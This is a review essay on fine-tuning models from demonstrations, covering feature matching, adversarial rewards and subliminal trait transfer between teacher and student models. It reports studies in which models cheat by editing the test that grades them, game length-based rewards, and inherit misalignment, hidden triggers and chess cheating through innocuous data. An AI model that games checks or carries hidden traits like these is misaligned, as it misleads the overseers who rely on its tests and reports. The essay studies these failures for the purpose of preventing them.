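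EBFT takes its features from a frozen copy of the model being trained. The copy reads each continuation, and EBFT records its activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers, then rescales them so that a few directions don't dominate. If the features are rich enough, only a perfect imitator has a loss of zero, and Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that this many activations come close to being rich enough. What the features represent seems to matter less than one might expect, since features from a copy with random weights worked only slightly worse and those from a much larger network worked about as well.

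They compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check, here a set of unit tests. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on up to 100,000 programming questions. These are the best results for each method across the settings they tried:

| | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | Prediction loss | Feature-matching loss |
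|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT did at least as well as RLVR without using any signal of whether an answer was correct. It also predicted held-out demonstrations better than SFT, even though SFT trains directly on predicting demonstrations. Jelassi and colleagues explain the better prediction by showing that, with rescaled features, EBFT approximately minimises a relaxed version of a divergence that is close to the KL divergence when the model is already near the data. This explains why the prediction loss should fall, but not really why it should fall further than under SFT.

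RLVR made the model better at passing tests and much worse at predicting how the demonstrators write. A developer who wants working code may not mind. The worse prediction matters more if the demonstrations also reflect qualities of good code that the tests don't measure.

An unoptimised version of EBFT took about 36 hours to make one pass through the programming data, compared with half an hour for SFT. EBFT also trained on continuations of only 8 tokens, so it matched features of short stretches of text rather than of complete answers. Its lead in feature matching did persist when the model wrote longer continuations.

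### Passing the test in a human way

RLVR gives a model no reason to care how it passes a check. VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplies the result of the check by a classifier's score:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes}\,]\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a response to prompt $x$ came from the demonstrator rather than the model. As in GAIL, the classifier keeps training as the model changes. An ideal classifier gives 0.5 to a kind of response that is equally common in both sources and 0.1 to one that is nine times as common in the model's responses, so the model gets less reward for a kind of response it overuses.

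A response that fails the check gets no reward, however human it looks. Damani and colleagues therefore don't need to decide how much weight to give human likeness relative to correctness. They also train the classifier only on model responses that pass, which directs it towards differences other than obvious mistakes.

In the bug-fixing experiment, the demonstrations were 22,000 human repairs to programs from coding competitions. VARL raised the share of fixes that passed all tests from 50% to 65%, and the sizes of its edits closely matched those of the human ones. RLVR reached similar accuracy but rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. The size of an edit is easier to see in a demonstration than the reason a fix works, and models trained with SFT or on the classifier's score alone learned to make small edits without getting much better at fixing bugs.

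For stories, Damani and colleagues used 25,000 human responses to writing prompts on Reddit. Because nothing can verify that a story is good, they checked whether another language model preferred the story to a human one. With a different model as the final judge, VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. RLVR scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. RLVR learned to repeat what the judge preferred, and so lost most of the variety in the demonstrations.

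### Cheating on a flawed checker

Damani and colleagues also tested VARL on a task with a faulty check. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a model some numbers and asks for an expression that uses each one once to reach a target. For example, given 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, one answer is 54/2 + 29. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that grades it, so it can pass by changing the test. The benchmark counts a response as cheating if it passes the returned test but fails the original one.

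OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations for this experiment and cheated in 10% of them. The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these demonstrations with SFT. During RLVR, the model then learned to edit the test instead of doing the arithmetic. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

Damani and colleagues also tried the usual safeguard, a penalty on the reverse KL divergence from an imitator (here the SFT model), computed from token probabilities. The cheating rate stayed above 96% with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, compared with 1% under VARL.

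They explain the difference by the level at which each method compares responses. A cheating response can reuse most of the SFT model's tokens and local patterns, so it can look ordinary token by token, while a classifier given both files can detect the altered test. This explanation seems right but incomplete. The KL between whole responses is the sum of the token terms, so cheating does increase the penalty, but only slightly.

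Suppose the SFT model cheats on 1% of problems and solves 20% honestly. A model that always cheats, and writes its cheats as the SFT model would, diverges from it by only about 4.6 nats, as in Cohen and colleagues' example of the dangerous action. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while cheating raises the chance of passing by about 0.8. The penalty would have to be about 17 times larger to cancel the gain. Damani and colleagues didn't test a coefficient that large on this task, and it might have worked better. In the story experiment, though, stronger penalties already limited the improvement in win rate.

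The classifier charges far more, and the price rises as cheating spreads. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat and 96% of the model's passing responses do, an ideal classifier gives

$$D(\text{cheat}) = \frac{0.10}{0.10+0.96} \approx 0.09, \qquad D(\text{honest}) = \frac{0.90}{0.90+0.04} \approx 0.96.$$

A cheat that always passes is then worth 0.09. An honest attempt that succeeds one time in five is worth about 0.19, which is more than the cheat even for a model that is bad at arithmetic. This fits the training run, where cheating rose around step 30 and then fell almost to zero.

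Scoring the whole response isn't enough by itself. When Damani and colleagues added the classifier's score to the result of the check instead of multiplying the two, the outcome on this task was substantially worse, because a response detected as cheating still kept its reward for passing the check.

The 1% cheating rate is also lower than matching alone would explain. Once cheating fell below 10% of the model's passing responses, an ideal classifier would treat it as evidence that a response was a demonstration, and start to reward it. This may not have happened because half the model responses shown to the classifier were randomly sampled from everything that had passed so far, which probably still included earlier cheats. Another possible reason is that a model that has almost stopped cheating rarely produces a cheat for training to reinforce. In either case, the low rate depended largely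 on most demonstrations being honest, because if most had cheated, the classifier would probably have favoured cheating.

Researchers have proposed a similar change for other kinds of agents. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for penalising drift in an agent's occupancy measure, instead of only in its action probabilities, and reports that this can prevent reward hacking in realistic environments. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a search for any penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and one that cheats. When the penalty was KL between occupancy measures, one way of choosing actions gave a suitable weight in every run in one gridworld and in no run in the other three. Another way of choosing actions gave one in about half the runs in two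 gridworlds and in no run in the other two.

Both cheating and real improvement may take an agent into situations the safe policy never reaches, so a measure of distance from past behaviour can't distinguish between them.

### Eight features with names

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), the method of Wiliński and colleagues, uses only demonstrations, whereas VARL also needs a check. PARED gives the demonstrations and the model's responses eight scores, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topics. Another language model rates helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic regression uses the scores to distinguish demonstrations from the model's responses. The reward is the logarithm of its estimated probability that a response is a demonstration, with a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

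Because the classifier is simple, a designer can read its weights and see which features raise the reward. The designer can also reward the same feature differently for different users. Wiliński and colleagues trained one model to answer both adults and children, with a separate classifier for each audience.

The table below shows how often a judge model chose each trained model's answers over those of the original 3-billion-parameter model, excluding ties. Direct maximisation means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without a classifier.

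| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| PARED after SFT | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Direct maximisation without SFT | 72.4% | not reported |
| Direct maximisation after SFT | 73.8% | not reported |

After SFT on 4,000 demonstrations, maximising the two ratings made the model worse, while learning from the demonstrations how the features fit together made it better. With 500 demonstrations, PARED helped even without SFT. The evidence for matching features over maximising them is mixed, because the ranking reversed on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On that model, direct maximisation after SFT won 75.9% of comparisons and PARED after SFT won 61.8%.

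It's also unclear that PARED's gains after SFT came from closer imitation. The classifier's reward was supposed to bring the model's features closer to the demonstrators'. In the main experiment, the distance between them instead increased during that stage, from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The same happened with Gemma and with a second set of prompts. The judge still rated the answers as improved. When PARED started from the original model without SFT, the distance fell by 69% in the main experiment, but the final answers were worse than after SFT.

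### Length as a shortcut

Length was one of PARED's eight features. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it, and the positive weights it had learned on length favoured responses much longer than the demonstrations. The language model's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 over training, while the demonstrations averaged 532. For adult users, the weights on length and its square alone would multiply the odds in favour of "demonstration" by about 10 for a response that grew by that much.

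By the end, the frozen classifier scored a demonstration above one of the model's responses only 7.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't distinguish them. It usually rated the model's responses as more "expert-like" than the experts' own, yet the model's win rate was just 58.1%. A weight on length can describe a real difference between two sets of responses and still be a bad objective, because it sets no limit on how far length should change.

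Retraining the classifier on the model's recent responses fixed most of this. If the model writes too much, the classifier learns to treat length as a sign that the model wrote the response, which lowers the model's reward. With retraining, average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8%, as shown in the table. Leaving length out worked about as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen classifier and 84.6% for a retrained one.

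Retraining the classifier isn't always enough. When Damani and colleagues showed VARL's classifier complete stories, it relied heavily on length even though it kept learning. The model's stories alternated between longer and shorter as the model and classifier adapted to each other, and the story judge's reward was lower. To fix this, they had another language model describe each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences, and showed the classifier only the description.

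Another option is to leave the text alone and change what the classifier has to distinguish. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a classifier separating expert reasoning from a model's will mostly learn differences in style. They add the model's own solutions to the good examples when those solutions reach the same answer as the expert, and add corrupted copies of expert solutions to the bad examples, so that both sets contain both styles.

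Training on this reward beat SFT in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, though this counts the best of three versions of the method each time. On school maths problems with human-written solutions, one model solved 85.8% with a reward at the end of the solution, 38.4% with a reward at every token, and 70.1% after SFT. The per-token reward did much worse here even though both rewards came from the same kind of classifier.

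### What a choice of features commits the designer to

The choice of features determines which differences from the demonstrator the reward can penalize. If a response contains a false claim that PARED's rating model misses, the classifier's reward does not discourage it. The KL penalty gives some protection, but it penalizes harmful and harmless changes equally if they are equally improbable. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the loss from missing features is not reassuring if the missing property is honesty.

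In VARL's bug-fixing and arithmetic experiments, the classifier was given only the final files, not the model's reasoning. This helped because the model learned to search through many more possible solutions before answering, and the classifier couldn't penalise it for reasoning differently from the demonstrator. But leaving out the reasoning would also let it drift in ways that a developer would dislike. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) found that features of how a task unfolds can distinguish people from AI agents even when their results match, so a designer who compares only results is treating those differences as unimportant.

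Including a feature also carries a risk, because the model can then optimise the measurement instead of the property. The risk is mild for length, since anyone can detect the problem by counting tokens. It would be harder to detect a model that had learned to get high helpfulness ratings without being more helpful, especially if the final judge had the same biases as the rater. Wiliński and colleagues used different models as rater and judge, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

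EBFT matches thousands of activations instead of a short list of chosen features, so it probably leaves out less, but the designer can no longer inspect the reward. PARED's weights showed directly that the reward had come to favour length. A similar shortcut spread across EBFT's activations would be much harder to find.

Fanconi and colleagues also judge the expert's intent when they sort solutions by their answers. They assume that the expert was trying to reach that answer, and that reasoning which gets there is usually good. This works well for arithmetic but would work less well for advice, where two people can recommend the same thing for very different reasons.

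### How far the tests went from the demonstrations

Although PARED's paper speaks of imitating humans, none of its demonstrations were human. The sources varied across the other two methods as well.

| Method | Source of the demonstrations | Test furthest from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| EBFT | People for translation; language models for programming solutions and for rewriting code from GitHub | Eight programming languages absent from training; Reddit comments with slang and typos |
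| VARL | People for bug fixes and stories; o4-mini for arithmetic | New problems and prompts of the same kinds |
| PARED | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | New prompts from the same collections |

EBFT has the best evidence of generalisation. Jelassi and colleagues trained only on Python and tested on C++, Rust, Java and five other languages. SFT lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4% and RLVR to 53.1%. For translation, they trained on clean, formal sentences and tested on Reddit comments and on film and television subtitles. EBFT scored 0.737 on a standard quality measure for the Reddit comments, against 0.703 for SFT and 0.705 for RLVR, but it did no better than SFT on the subtitles.

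These tasks test skill. A Rust programmer and a Python programmer both want a program that works, so the model can succeed without learning anything new about what people want. The arithmetic task comes closer to testing intent, because passing the check and solving the problem are different goals there. But Damani and colleagues trained and tested on the same loophole. A model that leaves the test file alone may have learned to solve the problem it was given, or only that editing the file loses reward. Distinguishing these explanations would require a task with a loophole that neither the demonstrations nor the classifier had covered.

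## Which dispositions a student model inherits from its teacher

A designer who makes an imitator match features of a response chooses which differences from the demonstrator should count. But a teacher model can also pass on traits that no reader could find in its responses. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Nature* in 2026 and called it *subliminal learning*.

In a well-known experiment, researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. Students also became misaligned, meaning they tended to give harmful answers, when trained on numbers, code or step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher. These traits usually passed only when the student and teacher came from the same base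 model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues cautioned that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. Dubiński and colleagues have since tried more complicated ones. One of their teachers answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only to match its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others. Students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

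A student model can pick up traits similar to its teacher's as well as the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for cities, animals and colours and found that students also came to prefer similar options, such as other cities in the same region. Students' preferences for these options often grew more than their preference for the teacher's favourite.

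### Why a shared starting point matters

The usual explanation assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights, $\theta_0$. It goes as follows:

1. The teacher acquires a trait through a small change in its weights, $\Delta_T$.
2. The same weights affect everything the teacher writes, so its outputs on unrelated text change too. For a small change, they change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight.
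3. The student, still at $\theta_0$, takes a training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\eta$, its weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$.
4. Therefore $\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$. The student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly along it if the outputs it has to match have changed at all.
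5. If the teacher's change was itself a small training step towards loving owls, the student's step also increases its love of owls.

Suppose a tiny network has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its preference for owls is $a$, and one of its outputs when it writes numbers is $a+b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ by 0.1, which raises the number output by the same amount. A student that starts as a copy of the original network can match that output by raising both weights by 0.05, which is what gradient descent does. The student therefore gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls. If the student were built differently, so that its number output was $b-a$, raising that output by 0.1 would lower $a$ by 0.05 and weaken its preference for owls.

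In this example, how much of the trait the student inherits also depends on how many outputs it must match. If it must also match a second output, $a-b$, the only solution is to raise $a$ by 0.1 and leave $b$ alone, so it acquires the whole trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version, in which the number of matched outputs limits how many aspects of the teacher's change can reach the student.

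Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the explanation on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognise 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The student's updates pointed only very slightly in a direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component, the student matched the three outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits.

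This is good evidence for the mechanism in a toy network. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees movement towards the teacher only for the first step near the shared start. Later steps may stop pointing towards the teacher, because $J$ changes with the student's weights.

### One teacher, three kinds of matching

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher fixed and varied what the student matched. They made each teacher by training a well-behaved model on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Every student started from the same well-behaved model and then learned from the teacher by SFT, on-policy distillation or off-policy distillation.

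The main training prompts covered 29 subjects and asked for advice, tutoring, criticism or summaries. Before using the teacher's responses to them, the researchers filtered out any that looked harmful. Another set of prompts contained only maths problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, and the untouched model 6.7%. These are the students' rates:

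| What the student matched | Varied prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's chosen tokens (SFT) | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own tokens (on-policy) | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities on its own text (off-policy) | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With varied prompts, SFT moved students 66% of the way from the untouched model's rate to the teacher's, and full-distribution matching moved them 85%. Both methods used the teacher's own text, so the difference most likely comes from how much of the teacher's distribution the student had to match.

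The on-policy result is harder to interpret. The student received the teacher's probability only for the token it had just written, not the full distribution, but it still went 79% of the way. Askin and colleagues suggest that the guidance worked because it applied to text the student was likely to write. The method also reverses the KL divergence, so this comparison can't isolate one cause. The student wasn't just learning to repeat its own occasional bad answers, because students became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues removed those answers before each update.

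Dubiński and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether a student inherits more by matching its teacher's probabilities than by training on the teacher's text alone. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill no model could have learned from ordinary text. Two students then learned from the teacher's continuations of word lists and answers to everyday requests, from which the researchers had removed digits and words related to the task. One student matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, and its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The other student learned from the same text by supervised fine-tuning, and its predictions explained none of the variation.

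Since SFT would produce the same student given unlimited text, richer matching probably lets traits pass with less data rather than making new kinds of transfer possible. The French-speaking backdoor fits this, as it also passed by SFT, peaking at 17% of prompts with women's names, but needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. This fiftyfold difference is only a rough guide because the two runs used different teachers.

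### What the teacher decides and what the data decide

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data determine how much is transferred. The maths results support the second claim, since students trained on maths saw 7,500 problems in each pass through the data, compared with 1,200 for those trained on varied prompts, and still picked up much less misalignment. (The paper gives the full-distribution figure for maths as 31.8% in one place and 28.0% in another, so the ranking of the three methods on maths is less certain.) A likely explanation, based on the shared-start argument, is that a teacher with bad medical judgement may solve equations almost exactly as the original model does, which leaves little difference for the student to copy.

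One experiment tested the claim about direction by separately varying which model wrote the text and which supplied the probabilities. The two models were misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. When the medical model supplied the probabilities, students gave misaligned medical advice about 75% of the time, whichever model had written the responses. When the sports model supplied them, the rate was 21% or 22%.

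This is strong evidence that the student follows the teacher that scores the text more than the writer of the text. With the prompts fixed, changing the teacher also greatly changed the amount of misalignment, as well as the "direction". Across the four kinds of prompt reported, the medical teacher's students were misaligned about 52% of the time, compared with 13% to 16% for the sports teacher's students.

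Students can also inherit good behaviour. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train students that were already misaligned, and all three methods brought the students' behaviour close to the original model's. An aligned teacher could repair a student even by scoring the bad answers that had corrupted it. Misaligned teachers, however, moved students only part of the way towards the teachers' own rates of misaligned behaviour. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this difference. If so, a model that had never been well-behaved might be much harder to repair.

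### An attitude to harm inside correct answers

Askin and colleagues' student models shared a starting point with their teachers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used students whose base models differed from their teachers' and trained them on more ordinary data, namely correct answers to science and reasoning questions.

The two teachers were copies of Qwen3-32B trained towards opposite attitudes to harm. Both were tested on ManagerBench, where an agent can either pursue its operational goal or give up some of it to avoid a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided the harm in 25% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. Neither differed significantly from the original model in general knowledge or in refusing harmful requests.

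Both teachers then answered the same questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, harm avoidance was 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 27.7 percentage points. With IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the gap was 23.5 points. The teachers differed by about 31 points, so much of their difference in attitude passed to the students through answers that were all correct.

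The students that avoided harm more often also tended to be less willing to do their job in scenarios where only property was at risk, so part of what they learned may have been general caution. The teacher's attitude did not consistently affect whether students refused harmful requests. A pair of teachers made from a Mistral model had weaker effects, and Granite students hardly differed whichever of the two they learned from.

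Tang and Yen also had the students write their own answers, while a Qwen3-32B teacher scored only the tokens they wrote. The gap between students of the two teachers was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 points for Granite. This shows that an attitude can pass without any text from the teacher, though the gap was much smaller with this on-policy method than with the teacher's text. Askin and colleagues, by contrast, found on-policy distillation stronger than SFT. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results disagree, but one possible reason is that Tang and Yen's teacher and student split text into different tokens, which makes token-by-token scoring less exact.

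### Divergence tokens

To find out what carries the attitude, Tang and Yen looked for *divergence tokens*, an idea Schrodi and colleagues had introduced for number sequences. A token in a response is a divergence token if, given the same preceding text, the teacher that wrote the response ranks it highest and the other teacher ranks a different token highest. About 2% of tokens qualified. Many were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and "hold" and "outcome" in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

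They then retrained the students without learning from those positions. As a control, they left out the same number of randomly chosen positions. These are the gaps in harm avoidance, in percentage points:

| Student | All tokens | Without random tokens | Without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Compared with random masking, leaving out the divergence tokens removed 64% of the gap for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no significant loss of accuracy. A small share of the tokens therefore accounts for much of the attitude, but other tokens contribute too.

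A developer worried about one teacher could use this method only by comparing that teacher with another whose attitude is known. Simpler precautions were less effective. When another model paraphrased the answers, a gap remained in all nine combinations of paraphraser and student. Later training on people's preferences about safety made students more harm-avoiding, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less so than students of the original Qwen model.

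### Why an attitude crossed between models when owls rarely do

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that subliminal learning should not work between different models. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in a fairly consistent direction, and Blank and colleagues found that a student trained on the numbers that model writes learns a similar shift. The shift also affects which numbers the model writes, but how it does so depends on the model's internal layout, so those numbers should have no connection with cats in a different model.

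They tested this by measuring whether a model's own vector for an animal or an emotion helped it predict text that another model had written with the same trait, not by training a student on another model's numbers. The vector helped much less reliably than it did with the model's own text, and OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on number sequences from one another, choosing the sequences that seemed most likely to affect each student. A Gemma student chose owls 29% of the time after training on sequences from a Gemma teacher that favoured owls. Students from a different family than their teacher chose owls only 0.8% to 2.1% of the time, and Qwen and Llama models chose owls about 1% of the time before this training.

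Transfer through numbers is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting point, but it can occur without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named them in 57% to 80%. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, detected some transfer between small models that shared neither starting weights nor the order of their training data, though it was usually far weaker than within one model.

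These results may be compatible with Tang and Yen's if an attitude to harm is a broader trait than a favourite animal and most models represent it in similar ways. Liu, Dong and colleagues' results with malicious teachers suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. When Qwen students were trained on numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher, 45% of their answers were malicious, compared with less than 1% when the teacher was Llama or Gemma.

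The training data seem to matter more. Tang and Yen's students learned from explanations in English, and words have much the same meaning for every model. A teacher that takes risks to people lightly may describe a physics problem in slightly different terms, without mentioning harm, and another model could connect those terms with the same attitude. The paraphrasing result supports this explanation, since a quirk specific to one model's internal layout should be less likely to survive another model's rewording. The explanation also fits earlier findings, summarised in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary language even when they hardly pass through numbers.

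Blank and colleagues' theory allows for this, because they say a steering vector has some effects specific to one model and others that different models share. Filtering text down to bare numbers removes most of the shared effects, while keeping only correct answers, as Tang and Yen did, removes far fewer.

The tests also differ in sensitivity. A student that chooses to avoid harm about half the time can easily shift in either direction, but one that almost never names owls might become noticeably more inclined to name them without ever answering "owl". This could hide some transfer between models in the animal experiments, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 29% and 2%.

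A useful next experiment would be to have Tang and Yen's two teachers write number sequences for the same Granite student. If the explanation based on language is right, most of the gap should disappear.

### Traits carried by scores and frequencies

Matching richer statistics transfers more of the teacher's dispositions, but even a very coarse signal can transfer some. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student wrote groups of eight lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge that preferred one animal gave each list a single score, based on the probability it assigned to the list, and reinforcement learning made higher-scoring lists more likely. The student never saw any text or token probabilities from another model.

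Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. The student picked up its judge's preference in 17 of 48 settings. When they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared in both settings where they tried it. The exact scores may not matter much, because replacing them with ranks made no detectable difference in two settings.

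The effects were small. In a typical case, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the two students, and the answers they gave rarely changed. With judges from another model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer. Those judges' animal preferences affected their scores, but they favoured different lists, which didn't push the student in the same direction. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers affected students in seven of twelve further settings and changed the students' answers in four, although two students moved away from the judge's preference.

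A developer who uses a copy of the student as a judge therefore has some reason to check the judge's unrelated preferences. The evidence is weaker for judges that explicitly grade helpfulness, because Kim and Choi derived their scores from the probabilities the judge assigned to the text.

Frequencies can carry a trait as well. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced each number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random, based only on how often each number came first in the biased teacher's sequences. Pythia students trained on these random sequences acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as those trained on the teacher's own sequences. For OLMo students, the range was 5% to 36%. The random sequences match the teacher's in little more than a set of averages, much like feature moments, so matching only a coarse statistic doesn't reliably keep a trait out of the student.

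### When the demonstrator is a person

None of these experiments had a human demonstrator. A person has no weights in common with the student, so the argument that relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights doesn't apply. If someone who loves owls writes down random numbers, there is no reason to expect a model trained on those numbers to love owls.

A person can't supply token probabilities either, so an imitator of people can't inherit traits by matching them, as it can even from an unrelated model. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained student models to match the probabilities that a bear-loving teacher assigned to the students' own text, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of this transfer was hardly subliminal, because the teacher gave "bear" and similar words a higher probability even where the text never used them. When the researchers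 excluded animal names from the matching in one pairing of different models, almost no transfer remained.

The route that Tang and Yen's results suggest would remain, since it relies on the meaning of words. Suppose a doctor writes accurate answers about drug doses but tends to play down side effects. A student model could learn that attitude from her phrasing, even if a reviewer approves every answer. Training on many doctors' answers would dilute only the habits they don't share. This extrapolates from experiments on models, and how strongly it applies to human writing is unknown.

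Training a student on human-written text doesn't keep out a model's traits if a model still scores the text. Askin and colleagues had misaligned teachers supply probabilities on reference solutions to maths problems instead of on their own solutions, and the students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. An unaltered teacher would have had no such effect, because its probabilities would already have matched the student's on every token.

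An aligned teacher model that shares the student's starting point can restore the student's good behaviour using text that has little to do with that behaviour. Human demonstrators can't do this, so people who want a model to share their values have to express them in what they write, as Anthropic tries to do in its value training.

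## Demonstrating good conduct and teaching the reasons for it

Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe the values they want a model to have in a document called a constitution or model spec. They then fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant acts as the document describes. But people with different values often act alike, so a model could match all those conversations and still act on the wrong values in other situations.

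A theory of what a model learns about values from such examples comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. Before fine-tuning, a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of characters that appear in its training text. When a developer trains it to give response $y$ to prompt $x$, the theory asks what sort of character would respond that way, and predicts that the assistant will become more like that character. One can write this as Bayes' rule, with $c$ for a character:

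$$P(c \mid x,y) \;\propto\; P(c)\,P(y \mid x,c).$$

Suppose a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in 50% of programs and a well-meaning programmer does so in 1%. One insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. But if the user asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would supply it, so the program would be little evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues cite experiments that are consistent with this. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code later produced text expressing a desire to harm people, but models trained on the same code with prompts that requested it did not become broadly misaligned.

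When two characters would respond identically, $P(y \mid x,c)$ is the same for both, and the model's other training decides between them.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this ambiguity deliberately. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it. They demonstrated it with cheese:

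1. They wrote two specs that called for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other by a liking for American culture.
2. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same conversations about cheese.
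4. They tested both on subjects that the conversations didn't cover.

The first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the demonstrations also contributed.

The persona theory explains this fairly well. Once the documents have linked cream cheese to affordability, each demonstration in which the assistant prefers cream cheese is evidence that it is the thrifty character the documents describe.

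The two models' training did differ overall, though, because the documents are also text that the models learned to match token by token. The experiment shows that demonstrations can fail to determine which value a model learns, and that other text can determine it.

An older experiment with simulated agents found much the same. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, rewarded agents for picking the odd one out among several objects. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents couldn't tell from the reward which property mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of the three properties. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour,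 while the others chose by the property in their explanations more than 85% of the time.

### From cheese to blackmail

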